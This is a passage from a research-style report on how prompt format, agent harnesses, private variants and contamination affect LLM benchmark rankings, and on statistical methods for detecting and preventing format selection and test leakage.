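| GLM4-32B, every question in all forms | 93.3 | 31.1 | 33.3% |
| Llama-3.1-8B, none | 67.1 | 6.7 | 10.0% |
| Llama-3.1-8B, every question in all forms | 90.1 | 13.4 | 14.9% |

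Training used the same amount of data in the second and third rows, so the gain came from the variety of forms rather than from more data. Size helped even more than this training did, since the larger GLM4 model was more consistent before the training than the smaller one was after it.

These forms are different tasks, not just different formats like a changed separator or label. Someone who recognises mercury in a list of four metals may not be able to name it unprompted, and a guess at a true-or-false statement is right half the time. A low ratio therefore partly measures limited knowledge. The gains from training on all forms were also smaller on outside questions. On BIG-bench Hard, GLM4-9B's accuracy rose by 0.9 points on multiple choice, 1.2 on open questions and 0.1 on true-or-false.

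*Prompt-agnostic Language Models*, a master's thesis from July 2026, investigated why training on many wordings helps so little. During training, software calculates how each parameter should change to improve the model's answer. The thesis calculated these changes separately for each wording of a question and found that, for 57% of the parameters, at least two wordings required changes in opposite directions. Ordinary training averages the changes, so opposing ones partly cancel.

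The thesis's first remedy discards the smallest changes, finds the direction that most wordings share, and averages only the changes in that direction. If three wordings produce changes of +4, +3 and −2, the ordinary average is +1.7, while this method gives +3.5. A second version discards changes at random and scales up the rest. In tests on four models from two families, these methods nearly halved the variation in results across wordings of the same question, with little loss of accuracy, when training updated all of a model's parameters. Other training methods raised accuracy but did not reliably reduce the variation.

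Such training would only partly stabilise a ranking. Even if halving the variance on single questions also halved the variance of the total score, the variance of the score difference between a model with this training and one without it would fall by only a quarter, because the second model would be as sensitive to format as before.

### Alignment tests and agents

Almost all of this evidence concerns questions with known answers. Tests of a model's honesty or other conduct could also be sensitive to the prompt, but there is little evidence on this. In a five-day project in July 2026, a small team rewrote prompts from tests that measure honesty, attempts to persuade, and sycophancy (telling users what they want to hear). They made 26 variations, from formatting and typos to tone and framing, and tried them on 14 models.

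The team had only seven original prompts and called its data noisy. It found no clear link between a model's general ability and its sensitivity to prompt changes, and larger changes did not consistently have larger effects. The clearest result was that presenting a situation as hypothetical made models more sycophantic, especially the weaker ones. The hypothetical framing changes the prompt's content, so this result is not evidence about format.

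A related problem affects agents, which use tools over many steps. An agent's harness determines which tools it gets, what stays in its context, how it learns of errors and when it stops. *Stop Comparing LLM Agents Without Disclosing the Harness* (2026) cites results on a short version of SWE-bench Verified, a test of repairing software. Claude Sonnet 4.5 scored 68% with one harness and 34% with another, and GPT-5 scored 46% and 12%. Both models lost 34 points, so their order stayed the same. The paper notes that these public harnesses differ in many ways at once, so it is impossible to tell what caused the gap.

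Controlled comparisons, which run the same models on the same tasks in each harness, disagree about rankings. *Beyond Final Scores* (2026) tested Claude Opus 4.7, GPT-5.5 and Kimi K2.7 Code on 36 research tasks, and the models ranked in the same order in all three harness settings. *What Does a Harness Buy?* (2026) tested seven models in three harnesses and found that no harness was consistently best. On its larger set of tasks, eight of the twelve comparisons of the same model in two harnesses showed a difference within five points. *The Scaffold Effect in Coding Agents* (Vats and Golev, 2026) found differences of 0 to 8 points for the same model, and only the largest was clearly more than chance. It also found that tokens per solved task differed by a factor of up to 40.

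*Finding the Right Fit* (2026), which covers 66 combinations of model and harness, and *When Agents Fail* (2026) both report that changing the harness can reorder models. In *The Harness Is the Model* (2026), which tested four models on compliance with banking rules, qwen3.8-flash-next ranked first when a reviewer checked its work (93.6%) and last when it had to search for the bank's policy (82.1%). But the confidence intervals of models next to each other in the ranking overlapped, and the test for whether harness effects differed between models fell just short of significance (p = 0.07).

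The controlled evidence that harnesses reorder agents is therefore thin, and none of these comparisons isolates the format of the prompt.

It is also unclear whether stronger agents are less sensitive. *Harness-Bench* (2026) ran ten models in seven harnesses on 274 tasks. When a task counted as solved at 80% of full credit, better models varied less between harnesses, with a rank correlation of −0.73 between average score and variation. When only full credit counted, the correlation was +0.16, so better models no longer varied less.

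## Choosing a format to win, and how to detect it

Developers usually choose the prompts behind the scores they publish, so they can raise a model's score without changing the model. Four different acts can leave the same trace, a score that is high in the published format and lower in others:

- Developers tune the prompt in good faith, looking for a format in which the model can show what it knows.
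- They try many formats on the benchmark itself and report only the best score.
- They test their own model in a good format and its rivals in a poor one. Llama could lead Su and colleagues' comparison of delimiters only in this way.
- They train the model on the benchmark's exact format, or on its questions.

### How much the best of many formats gains

Suppose a model's scores across formats follow a normal distribution with a standard deviation of 3 points. The chance that all of n random formats score less than x standard deviations above the average is Φ(x)ⁿ. For ten formats this chance is one half when x is 1.50, so the best of ten has an even chance of beating the average by 4.5 points or more. The expected gain is slightly higher:

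| Formats tried | Expected gain, in standard deviations | Gain if the standard deviation is 3 points |
|---|---|---|
| 2 | 0.56 | 1.7 |
| 3 | 0.85 | 2.5 |
| 10 | 1.54 | 4.6 |
| 30 | 2.04 | 6.1 |
| 100 | 2.51 | 7.5 |

Most of the gain comes from the first few formats tried. A developer who picks the best of ten formats for its own model and the worst of ten for a rival can expect to shift the gap between them by about 9.2 points, if both models' scores vary equally across formats.

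When only one model switches to a better format, the format's shared effect doesn't cancel. The relevant standard deviation is therefore that of the model's own scores across formats, which includes both the shared effect and the model-format interaction. Even a standard deviation of half a point would be enough to change the order at the top of some leaderboards. Choosing the best of ten formats would then gain a model about 0.8 points, and the top four models in *Humanity's First Exam*, Google's 2026 test of questions that most people find easy, are within one point of each other.

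Part of the gain is luck with the particular questions. If chance accounts for a quarter of the variance between formats, about 3.5 of the 4.6 points would remain on fresh questions. Developers who choose a format on separate practice questions report only this remaining gain. The improvement is real, but it still distorts the ranking if nobody searched for a better format for the competing models.

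### A leaderboard where developers set the prompt

An embedding model turns a text into a list of numbers, so a search engine can find texts with similar meanings by comparing their lists. Many of these models take a short instruction along with the text. MTEB (Massive Text Embedding Benchmark) is a widely used set of tests for such models. Its software uses one instruction per task, but developers who contribute a model can set their own.

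Kostiuk and Enevoldsen (2026), in *One prompt is not enough*, measured how much can be gained from this freedom. They tested six open models on 11 tasks, including search, classification and judging how similar two sentences are. Three language models wrote the alternative instructions, which numbered between 38 and 45 per task after near-duplicates were removed. These instructions differ in wording rather than format, but selecting the most favorable one works the same way.

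The study ranks models by Borda count, in which a model earns a point on each task for every rival it beats. Kostiuk and Enevoldsen gave each model in turn its best prompt on every task and compared it first with rivals using their default prompts, then with rivals using their worst prompts. The ranks in the table are averages over 1,000 random resamplings of the tasks and prompts, so they are not whole numbers.

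| Model | All use defaults | Own best, rivals' defaults | Own best, rivals' worst |
|---|---|---|---|
| KaLM-mini | 1.5 | 1.5 | 1.0 |
| Qwen3-0.6B | 1.5 | 1.5 | 1.0 |
| e5-large | 3.0 | 3.0 | 1.0 |
| bge-large | 4.1 | 3.9 | 1.1 |
| bge-base | 5.4 | 4.4 | 1.1 |
| bge-small | 5.6 | 4.2 | 1.2 |

Developers who improve only their own model's prompts raise its rank by at most 1.3 places, and the top three models gain no places. The paper's text reports a larger move for bge-large, from fifth place to third, but that model's resampled rank hardly changes.

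Every model can rank first, or close to first, when its rivals use their worst prompts. Kostiuk and Enevoldsen present this result as an upper limit. Contributors to MTEB can't arrange it because each sets only its own prompts, but a company that runs all the models for its own announcement could. The worst prompt can bring a model's score close to zero. On a test of finding arguments about controversial questions, bge-small scored 0.576 with its default prompt and 0.009 with its worst.

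A default can also be a poor choice. The bge models use "Represent this sentence for searching relevant passages:" for every task, even for sorting tweets by sentiment. Changing it to "Label this example:" raised bge-base's score on the tweets from 0.417 to 0.518. A developer could justify this change because sorting tweets is not a search task. But that prompt was also the best of more than 40, and the published score would be the same whether the developer chose it because it suited the task or because it scored highest.

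### Private variants on Chatbot Arena

Developers can also select among versions of a model. Chatbot Arena, now called Arena, ranks models by people's votes and lets companies test unreleased models under invented names. In *The Leaderboard Illusion*, Singh, Nan and colleagues (2025) counted the private variants they could identify between January and March 2025. Meta had 27 before it released Llama 4, Google had 10, and academic labs had none. A company could see the scores of all its variants and publish only the best score. Several of the researchers work for Cohere, which has its own models on the leaderboard.

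Singh and colleagues submitted the same model, Aya-Vision-8B, twice to see how much a second entry could help. The two copies scored 1,052 and 1,069, and four other models ranked between them. Two different versions of the larger Aya-Vision-32B scored 1,059 and 1,097, with nine models between them.

Arena replied that the error ranges of the identical copies overlap, so the gap between them is noise. That is correct, but a company that keeps the higher of two noisy scores still benefits from the noise. The ranges extend about 20 points either side, which implies a standard error of about 11 points if they are 95% intervals. With that standard error, the better of two identical copies would score 6 points too high on average, and the best of 27 would score about 22 points too high.

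More votes reduce this bias. In Arena's simulation, the gain for 50 variants with 3,000 votes was about 11 points, equivalent to winning 51.6% of votes against an equal model. Singh and colleagues simulated much larger gains, but their paper is inconsistent, giving about 100 points from 10 variants in one place and about 50 points from 20 in another. Arena objected that these figures depend on the assumed gap between variants. A small gain can still matter when the leaders are close. In *A Unified Perturbation Framework for Analyzing Leaderboard Stability and Manipulation*, Oyarhoseini, Lin and Karimi (2026) changed the top model by reversing just three well-chosen votes out of 57,477 from Arena.

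Arena's technical note, *Feedback on Figure 7*, distinguishes luck from real differences between variants. The part of a variant's score that is due to luck shrinks as people vote on the released model, and Arena considers helping companies find their best model part of a benchmark's job. The same distinction applies to prompt formats. Testing on new questions removes the gain that came from luck, but not the gain from a format that really suits the model.

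A score can also mislead when the model really does fit the test. Meta's Llama 4 entry on the leaderboard was a version customised to appeal to human voters. In a statement quoted by the software developer Simon Willison (2025), Arena said that Meta should have made this clearer. Willison also criticised Arena's first reply to Singh and colleagues for not addressing companies' freedom to withdraw weaker variants without publishing their scores.

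Arena has since changed some of its rules. In May 2025, when it was called LMArena, it began treating scores differently if a company had tested more than 10 variants in parallel, marking the score as provisional until it had 2,000 new votes (LMArena, 2025). Under its current policy, *Live and Community-Driven AI Model Evaluation*, Arena marks the score of any model tested anonymously before release as preliminary until it has enough new votes. Companies may still test several variants, withdraw them and receive the results privately.

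An earlier version of the policy, Arena's *Live and Community-Driven LLM Evaluation* (2026), also let the provider of a public model choose its system prompt, the standing instructions a model receives before a conversation. The current policy omits that provision without specifying whether the practice has ended.

### Is the reported format an outlier?

An auditor can test whether a published format suits a model unusually well by comparing it with other formats that have the same meaning. Sclar and colleagues' grammar is one source of these. Suppose the auditor draws 19 formats at random and runs the model on each. If the developer had also picked a format at random, without looking at scores, each of the 20 would be equally likely to come first. The published format would therefore beat all the others with a probability of 1/20, or 0.05. With m random formats, of which k score at least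 as high as the published one,

p = (k + 1) / (m + 1)

This test misses many cases. If a developer reported the best of N random formats, the highest scorer among all N + 19 formats is equally likely to be any of them, so the chance of detection is N/(N + 19). That is 34% for the best of 10 and 61% for the best of 30. If the auditor draws more formats and keeps the threshold at 0.05, the chance of detection approaches 1 − 0.95^N, which is 40% and 79% for the same two cases. An auditor who tests twenty honest developers should also expect to flag about one of them.

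Rival models need to run on the same formats, because some formats suit almost every model. In Parupudi's fragility grid, Llama3.3-70b scored 83.2 with the reference configuration and no higher with any of the other 25. That result alone gives a p-value of 1/26, about 0.04, if no other configuration tied. But Gemma4-31b and Qwen3-14b also came within a point of their highest scores with the reference configuration, so it was an easy one.

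The auditor can remove this shared effect by ranking the formats by the model's lead over its rivals instead of by its score. If Model X averages 79 in the other formats and scores 84 in the published one, while its rival averages 77 and scores 82, both gain five points and X leads by two either way. Only an unusually large lead in the published format would suggest that the format favours X.

Testing the rivals also shows when a developer gave them a worse format. The favoured model's scores might look normal, but a rival's published score would fall near the bottom of that rival's range.

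Even a correctly run test can flag an honest developer. On STS15, a sentence-similarity benchmark, Kostiuk and Enevoldsen found the default prompt was the best for all six models. With 44 alternatives, that gives each model a p-value of about 0.02. One innocent explanation is that developers recommend the prompts they used in training. Such a prompt isn't like a random draw, as the test assumes, so a low p-value shows only that the prompt is unusually good for the model.

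### Shuffling the options

Other tests check for contamination, the presence of benchmark questions in a model's training data. A model that has memorised a question may also have memorised the order of its options. Ni, Kong and colleagues (*Training on the Benchmark Is Not All You Need*, 2024) write out a question with its four options in all 24 orders and measure the probability the model assigns to each complete text. If the original order is the most probable, they flag the question as leaked. If the model had no preference among the orders, this would happen by chance for one question in 24, or 4.2%.

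Ni and colleagues checked the method by training models on 500 questions, then testing them on those and 500 others. The rates below follow from the accuracy and recall they report.

| Test | Times the model saw each question | Leaked questions flagged | Other questions flagged |
|---|---|---|---|
| MMLU, LLaMA2-7B | 1 | 62% | 20% |
| MMLU, LLaMA2-7B | 5 | 95% | 18% |
| CMMLU (in Chinese), Qwen2-7B | 1 | 26% | 6% |
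| CMMLU (in Chinese), Qwen2-7B | 5 | 98% | 5% |

On MMLU, the method flagged four or five times as many of the other questions as chance would predict. Some answer options have a natural order, such as numbers from smallest to largest, which a model may prefer even if it wasn't trained on the question. LLaMA-2's original training data may also have included some of the questions.

The flagged share therefore means little without a comparison. *AnesSuite* (2025) applied the method to a new set of anaesthesia questions and flagged about 10% of them for most models, which is within the range of false alarms. The evidence is clearer for CMB, a Chinese medical test with five options per question, where chance would flag one question in 120. Ni and colleagues found that the method flagged 42% for Qwen2-72B, and that the Qwen models' rates were almost ten times those of other models. A natural order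 of the options is unlikely to explain this gap, because it should have affected the other models too.

If a developer shuffles the options before training, the training data no longer has them in their original order, so Ni and colleagues search for any order that is unusually probable. This test was right about half the time after one pass through the leaked questions, no better than guessing, and reached 80% on MMLU after ten passes.

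In *Simulating Training Data Leakage in Multiple-Choice Benchmarks for LLM Evaluation*, Hidayat, Al Kautsar and colleagues (2025) compared option shuffling with a test of whether the model can reproduce the text of the options. They trained four models for ten passes on 300 questions, then tried to tell these apart from 300 questions the models had not been trained on. Their measure, F1, combines the share of leaked questions found with the share of flags that are correct. Flagging every question would score 67 out of 100. Shuffling scored 78 to 96, reproducing the options scored 82 to 100, and a third method, which removes part of the question, scored 51 to 71. Ten passes is a lot of exposure, so these figures probably overstate how well the tests work on accidental leaks.

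### Shuffling the questions

Oren, Meister and colleagues (2023) shuffle whole questions instead of options in *Proving Test Set Contamination in Black Box Language Models*. Benchmarks circulate as files in a fixed order. If that order is random, a model that never saw the file should not systematically assign it a higher probability than any other order. The simplest version of the test compares the original order with m shuffled ones and uses the same formula as the test for an outlying format, so the smallest possible p-value is 1/(m + 1).

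A faster version splits the file into sections. For each section, it subtracts the average log probability of the shuffled orders from that of the original order. A t-test checks whether the average difference is above zero. This can give very small p-values with only about 50 shuffles per section.

Oren and colleagues trained a model with 1.4 billion parameters on text that included ten benchmark files. The test detected all seven files that appeared ten times or more, with p-values below one in a billion, but missed all three that appeared once, with p-values between 0.16 and 0.48. In another experiment, the test became reliable when a file appeared about four times.

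The false-alarm rate stays at the chosen level only if the file's order is random. Oren and colleagues excluded 14 of MMLU's 57 subject files because the test flagged them for a model that could not have seen them. On the remaining files and seven other benchmarks, they found little sign of contamination in the open models they tested. *MEGAVERSE* (2023) applied the same test to open models on multilingual benchmarks and reported contamination in all but one. Both results could be right, since the benchmarks differ, but files in a non-random order could also have produced the *MEGAVERSE* result.

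The test also needs the probabilities of long texts, which many commercial services don't provide, and it cannot detect a paraphrased benchmark.

A negative result means little if the test had a small chance of finding a leak. Shihab, Akter and Sharma (2026), in *When Is Benchmark Contamination Detectable?*, cite an evaluation of contamination tests on 25 models in which only 201 of 335 verdicts were correct. They also give a rough formula for the smallest leak that an audit of m questions can detect 80% of the time, with a 5% false-alarm rate:

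smallest detectable share = 2.486 / (e√m)

Here e is the average difference between leaked and clean questions on the detector's scale, in standard deviations. If e is 0.5, an audit of the 198 questions in GPQA Diamond would reliably detect a leak only if at least 35% of them had leaked. The formula proved inaccurate for small audits, so the 35% figure is only a guide.

Training after a leak can make the leak even harder to detect. *On The Fragility of Benchmark Contamination Detection in Reasoning Models* (2025) found that several detectors performed close to random guessing after contaminated models went through reinforcement learning, in which a model attempts problems and receives rewards for good answers.

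### Why a drop does not prove cheating

A drop in score under a new format or wording is weak evidence of contamination, because clean models also lose points. *Contamination Inflates Scores but Rarely Reorders Large Language Model Leaderboards* (Xiao and Cheng, 2026) compared original and paraphrased questions on four benchmarks. The clean reference models scored about 21 points lower on the paraphrased HellaSwag, probably because paraphrasing made the endings harder to tell apart. Some deliberately contaminated models dropped by about as much. Alzahrani and colleagues' suspicion that Yi-6b was contaminated is weak for the same reason.

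A contaminated model can also keep most of its advantage when the wording changes. In *CleanScore*, Opoku and Banahene (2026) deliberately trained four models on 100 questions from GSM8K. Accuracy rose by 25 points on the leaked wording and by 19 points on unseen paraphrases, so comparing the two wordings would reveal only 6 of the 25 points.

This limits a more reassuring result from Xiao and Cheng. Among 47 public models, the rankings on original and paraphrased questions correlated at 0.997, and no model moved more than three places. The ranking on newly written questions, where memorised answers should help less, still correlated with the original ranking at 0.972. Contamination therefore probably did not reorder these models much, though a high correlation is easier to reach in a group that ranges from weak to strong models. However, a model deliberately trained on the GSM8K test questions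 fell 17 places when Xiao and Cheng ranked it on paraphrases.

Even firm evidence that a model was trained on the test questions does not show that anyone intended it. Benchmarks are widely copied online, and developers' filters miss some of the copies. The outlier test cannot show intent either, because a published format can rank first whether the developer tuned it carefully on practice questions, searched for the best test score, or trained the model on that format. Telling these apart requires the developer's records of which formats they tried, on which questions, and how much effort they put into the rivals' prompts.

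### Removing the choice

Choosing a format to win is easier to prevent than to detect. The simplest rule is to fix the format before anyone sees a score. This stops developers from picking the best result afterward, but if the format is public in advance, they can train on it.

The operator of a leaderboard can avoid this by publishing a set of permitted formats and drawing one at random after developers have submitted their models. Every model would then be tested in the same format, and preparing for a single format would rarely help. A developer that runs its model on its own servers can record the prompts during the first test and learn the format. Singh and colleagues note that companies hosting their own models on Arena can collect every prompt sent to them. Each new round of testing therefore needs a new draw.

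Hidden questions protect against contamination in a similar way. *Toward a theory of Evaluability* (2026) lists several methods, including encrypting the test files, generating new questions with a program and planting "canaries", unique strings that can later reveal whether a model trained on the file. Another method evaluates a model on a hidden test using homomorphic encryption, which allows calculations on data that stays encrypted. For public benchmarks, Oren and colleagues recommend that creators take the easy precaution of shuffling the questions before release and saying that they did, so that the order test is valid.

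An independent evaluator who runs every model can also stop developers from giving their rivals a worse format. But the evaluator must limit repeated entries, or developers can still submit many variants and keep the best score. Singh and colleagues recommend that Arena publish every submitted score permanently and cap private testing, for example at three variants at a time. The cap alone would not be enough, since the best of three equally good variants still scores about 0.85 standard deviations above their average.

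## Testing on many formats and reporting the spread

Choosing one format at random keeps developers from picking a favourable one, but the chosen format can still favour a model by chance. Testing every model in several formats reduces the effect of chance and shows how much the result depends on format. The evaluator then has to decide which formats to include, how to combine the scores, and whether all the models should get the same prompts.

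### Choosing the formats

A simple procedure is to list the permitted values for each part of the prompt, such as four sets of option labels and three ways to punctuate them, and then draw combinations at random. An evaluator who picks formats by hand can favour a model without meaning to. If the evaluator instead draws them at random and publishes the list and the seed, anyone can check the selection. The International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science describes preregistration, in which evaluators settle their methods before they collect data, as best practice. The list of formats is an obvious item to include in a preregistration.

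Every model should run in the same formats, so that shared effects cancel. How many formats an evaluator needs depends on how close the models are. Under the variance model described earlier, the average lead over F formats has a standard error of s√2/√F, where s is the standard deviation of the model-format interaction. A 95% interval around the lead excludes zero if F is at least

2 × (1.96 × s / lead)²

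If s is 3 points, a two-point lead needs 18 formats and a one-point lead needs 70. If s is 1 point, the same leads need 2 and 8 formats. These figures assume that s is known and that the benchmark has enough questions to make their noise negligible. An evaluator who has to estimate s from the same formats needs several more.

Including formats that nobody uses can distort the reported spread. *DOVE* (Habba, Arviv and colleagues) combined six sets of option labels, seven separators, six option orders, 13 phrasings of the instruction and two numbers of examples (none or five) to give 6,552 versions of each question. The accuracy of OLMo, a small open model, ranged from 1% to 99% on HellaSwag. But one of the six orders always puts the correct answer first. Fixing the answer's position can greatly raise or lower the score of a model with position bias, so much of the range may come from orders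 that an ordinary benchmark would never use.

One strange layout affects an average over formats less than it affects a range, but it still changes the average. If nobody uses a fifth of the formats, a fifth of the average measures how well a model handles odd input. That can be worth reporting separately as a stress test. For the main result, evaluators can reasonably follow the network's advice on realism, which is that the prompt format in a test for a customer-facing product should resemble the way customers will use the product.

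A set containing only close variants of the standard prompt has the opposite problem. Habba and colleagues found that, with the standard prompt, the open model Mistral-7B scored more than one standard deviation above its average across prompts on 35 of the 57 MMLU subjects. If scores were normally distributed, a randomly chosen prompt would do so on about nine. Mistral's training data may have included the standard layout, or the set may have included many poor alternatives. Either way, the standard prompt was not typical of the set.

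There is no rule for deciding which formats are reasonable. Maia Polo, Xu and colleagues (2024) acknowledge in *Efficient multi-prompt evaluation of LLMs* that the main difficulty shifts from choosing one prompt to choosing a set of them. They add that each choice matters less when the set is large. This is true of the average score, but a single format can still determine the minimum or maximum.

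### Average, worst or best format

The table shows invented scores for three models in five formats.

| Format | Model X | Model Y | Model Z |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 84 | 80 | 75 |
| 2 | 78 | 79 | 76 |
| 3 | 72 | 79 | 75 |
| 4 | 75 | 78 | 76 |
| 5 | 66 | 68 | 74 |
| *Average* | 75.0 | **76.8** | 75.2 |
| *Worst* | 66 | 68 | **74** |
| *Best* | **84** | 80 | 76 |

Model Y has the highest average, Z has the best worst score, and X has the highest single score. If the evaluator drops format 5 because nobody uses it, Y's worst score rises to 78 and Z no longer has the best worst score. The winners by average and by best score stay the same.

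Mizrahi and colleagues, who tested thousands of paraphrased instructions, proposed choosing the summary according to its use. The average suits developers who want to know how well a model copes with varied prompts. The maximum suits a team that is building one application and has time to find a good prompt. For a platform that will serve many different tasks, they proposed a combined score:

combined score = best × (1 − (best − average))

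with scores written as fractions. Model X gets 0.84 × (1 − 0.09) = 0.76, Y gets 0.80 × (1 − 0.032) = 0.77, and Z gets 0.76 × (1 − 0.008) = 0.75. The formula rewards a high best score and penalises a model whose best score is far above its average. The exact weight of the penalty is arbitrary, so the average and the best score are more informative when reported separately.

Maia Polo and colleagues prefer quantiles. The median describes typical performance, the 95% quantile is roughly what an expert prompt writer could achieve, and the 5% quantile is what a consumer without that skill might get. With 100 formats, the 5% quantile is the fifth-lowest score, so it stays the same however low the other four are. Adding formats also tends to make the minimum and maximum more extreme, but not the quantiles. With 20 formats or fewer, however, the 5% quantile is the lowest score.

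For risk assessment, the network suggests using worst-case statistics. In a test of a dangerous ability, such as helping with cyberattacks, the worst case for the public is the format in which the model scores *highest*. A low score in a clumsy format doesn't show that the model is safe if an attacker can easily write a better prompt.

### One prompt for all, or each model's best

Most leaderboards give every model the same prompt. This takes little effort and avoids the question of whether one model's prompt received more work than another's. The Stanford team that built the HELM harness also wanted to encourage models that respond well to plain requests, without "model-specific incantations".

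One reason to let prompts differ between models is that companies rarely use a model with a prompt written for its competitor. A buyer who plans to spend a week improving the prompt wants to know how the models compare after that week. Safety evaluators also need to know what a model can do when someone asks in the right way.

Aali, Mohsin and colleagues (2025), in *Structured Prompts Improve Evaluation of Language Models*, tested how much the choice of policy matters on HELM. They ran six models on seven benchmarks, four of them medical, with five kinds of prompt:

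- HELM's own prompt, with no examples and no request for reasoning.
- The same instruction in the template of DSPy, a program that builds prompts from structured fields.
- The DSPy template with a request to reason step by step.
- The reasoning prompt with up to three examples, which a random search selected.
- The reasoning prompt with both the instruction and the examples selected by a more elaborate search.

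The table shows each model's average over the seven benchmarks. The last column uses whichever of the five kinds of prompt gave the model its highest average.

| Model | HELM's prompt | DSPy template | With reasoning | Model's best |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| o3 Mini | 70.9 | 73.2 | 72.7 | 73.2 |
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | 64.8 | 65.1 | 69.4 | 69.8 |
| Gemini 2.0 Flash | 61.4 | 61.7 | 66.2 | 66.2 |
| GPT-4o | 61.0 | 59.7 | 65.7 | 65.9 |
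| Llama 3.3 70B | 57.2 | 59.2 | 64.0 | 64.2 |
| Qwen3 4B | 47.8 | 49.3 | 59.0 | 60.4 |
| *Average* | *60.5* | *61.4* | *66.2* | *66.6* |

Giving each model its best prompt raised scores by about six points on average. Almost all of the gain came from prompting models to reason, which an evaluator can do with a single shared prompt. Searching for a separate prompt for each model added less than half a point. o3 Mini gained the least, probably because it reasons before answering even when not prompted to.

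Aali and colleagues report that the ranking changed on five of the seven benchmarks when each model got its best prompt. Of 105 comparisons (15 pairs of models on each of seven benchmarks), 13 reversed. The leader changed on two benchmarks. On MMLU-Pro, a harder version of MMLU, o3 Mini led Claude by 77.1 to 76.3 with HELM's prompt but trailed it by 78.4 to 80.6 when each model got its best prompt. On a test of medical calculations, o3 Mini went from leading by 13 points to trailing by 0.6. Both new leads are small compared with the error ranges, which extend two to three points either side of each score, but the loss of the 13-point lead is too large to be chance.

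The six models ranked in the same order by overall average with all five kinds of prompt. Averaging over benchmarks removed the reversals, at least among models this far apart.

The second column is the study's closest test of format alone, since only the template around the instruction changed. Average accuracy rose by less than a point, but 12 of the 105 comparisons reversed, again on five benchmarks. Llama gained 15.4 points on GPQA, while Gemini lost 6.7 on GSM8K. Switching between two shared prompts therefore reversed comparisons about as often as switching from a shared prompt to individually chosen ones. However, some of the reversed pairs had nearly equal scores, and the DSPy template adds about 138 tokens, so it changes more than punctuation.

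Asking models to reason also made their scores vary less between prompts. On the medical calculations, Aali and colleagues compared three prompts that asked for reasoning with three similar ones that did not. With reasoning, the standard deviation between prompts fell from 3.5 points to 1.0 for Qwen3 4B, and from 1.0 to 0.2 for GPT-4o. An evaluator who lets models reason may therefore need to test fewer formats.

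If models are tested with different prompts, each model should at least get the same amount of prompt searching. In this study the two search methods tried 16 and 13 candidates, and even the most expensive search cost less than $10. Aali and colleagues warn that their results could encourage developers to tune prompts for leaderboards, and suggest that evaluators report the search budget, fix the family of permitted prompts, or summarise scores over several settings.

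The questions used for searching must also be separate from those used for the final score. Aali and colleagues say that neither search method saw the test questions. This is doubtful for GPQA, because they list 448 questions for searching and 446 for testing, but the largest version of GPQA has only 546. The overlap probably mattered little, since each prompt contained at most three solved examples.

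The network recommends dividing a benchmark into three parts: two to five questions to explore by hand, 70–80% for tuning, and 20–30% for the final score. This leaves few questions for the final score on a small benchmark. GPQA Diamond would keep only 40 to 59 of its 198, and a score of 80% on 50 questions has a standard error of 5.7 points, which is larger than most of the format effects the evaluator is trying to handle. The network calls the percentages a rule of thumb and notes that the absolute number of tuning questions is usually what matters. For GPQA Diamond, an evaluator could tune on the GPQA questions that the Diamond set leaves out.

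### Making many formats affordable

Running every format in full is often practical on a small benchmark. Testing 18 formats on GPQA Diamond takes 3,564 replies per model, about a quarter as many as a single run of MMLU. Testing the same 18 formats on MMLU would take about 253,000 replies.

The alternative that needs the least compute is to assign each question one of the formats at random and use the same assignment for every model. This takes no more compute than an ordinary run and gives an unbiased estimate of the average score over those formats. Estimates for individual formats are less precise, because each format gets only a share of the questions. With 18 formats on MMLU, each gets about 780 questions, and a score of 80% on that many has a standard error of 1.4 percentage points.

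PromptEval, the method of Maia Polo and colleagues, estimates the whole distribution of scores from a small sample. Imagine a table with a row for each template and a column for each question, in which every cell is right or wrong. PromptEval fills in a few cells by running the model and predicts the others. For the predictions it uses a simple version of the item response formula described earlier, with templates in the place of models. The probability of a right answer to question j under template i is

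1 / (1 + e^(−(θ_i − β_j)))

where θ_i is higher for templates that help the model and β_j is higher for harder questions. The procedure has four steps:

1. Take a template that has had the fewest runs so far, and pair it with a question that has also had the fewest. This keeps the sample balanced.
2. Run the model on that pair, record whether it was right, and repeat until the budget is gone.
3. Find the values of θ and β that best fit the recorded answers.
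4. For each template, combine the recorded answers with the predicted probabilities for all the questions it did not get.

Suppose a model has answered 20 of 100 questions using one template and got 15 right, or 75%. If the fitted formula predicts an average of 70% on the other 80, the estimate for all 100 is 0.2 × 75 + 0.8 × 70 = 71%. The prediction can correct for luck in the sample, such as when those 20 questions are easier than the rest.

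At the smallest budget tested, 200 runs are spread over 100 templates, so each template gets two questions. A simple average for each template could then only be 0, 50 or 100%, which is too coarse to be useful. PromptEval does better because it uses the same estimates of question difficulty for all templates. Its more advanced versions also predict θ from features of the template, such as the number of colons and line breaks, or from a numerical representation of its text, so results from one template can improve the estimates for similar ones.

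Maia Polo and colleagues tested PromptEval on tasks for which they had the full table, so they could compare its estimates with the true scores. The data covered MMLU, with 100 templates and 15 open models, and the results that Mizrahi and colleagues had published for BIG-bench Hard and LMENTRY. All versions of PromptEval had smaller errors than simple averaging at budgets from 200 to 1,600 runs per task. The estimate of the median was usually accurate with 200 runs, about 1% of the table for a BIG-bench Hard task. On all of MMLU, 28,000 replies instead of 1.4 million were enough to estimate quantiles across the 100 templates accurately, which is the same budget as two ordinary evaluations. The advantage over simple averaging was smaller with only 20 templates.

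PromptEval's errors were larger at the extremes of the distribution, so an evaluator with a small budget can trust its estimate of the median more than its estimates of the best and worst formats and the spread between them. FormatSpread, the search described earlier, focuses its runs on the extremes.

The published error is calculated by sorting the true scores and the estimated scores separately, then averaging the differences between the two lists. It can therefore be small even if the estimates attach the scores to the wrong templates. To count the formats in which one model beats another, an evaluator needs the right score for each template. Maia Polo and colleagues prove that these individual estimates also become accurate with enough data, provided the formula is correct. But the formula assumes that a template makes every question easier or harder by the same amount on the scale of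 θ. A layout that makes questions harder only when the answers are numbers would violate that assumption.

Averaged over all MMLU subjects, each model's score varied fairly little across the 100 templates, and Llama-3-70B-Instruct always came first. Within single subjects, most models had an average spread of around 10 points. Some of that spread is chance, since a subject has only about 246 questions on average, but its larger size within subjects suggests that the best format differs by subject and that much of the effect cancels out in the overall average. The templates came from the grammar of Sclar and colleagues, so the scoring method did not vary.

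LLM judges also need to be tested on many prompts, with the spread reported. Maia Polo and colleagues wrote 100 prompts for an LLM judge that compared replies from four models of similar ability. The ranking of the four models changed with 36% of the prompts. PromptEval estimated the distribution of each model's scores from about 1,600 of the 80,500 possible judgments per model.

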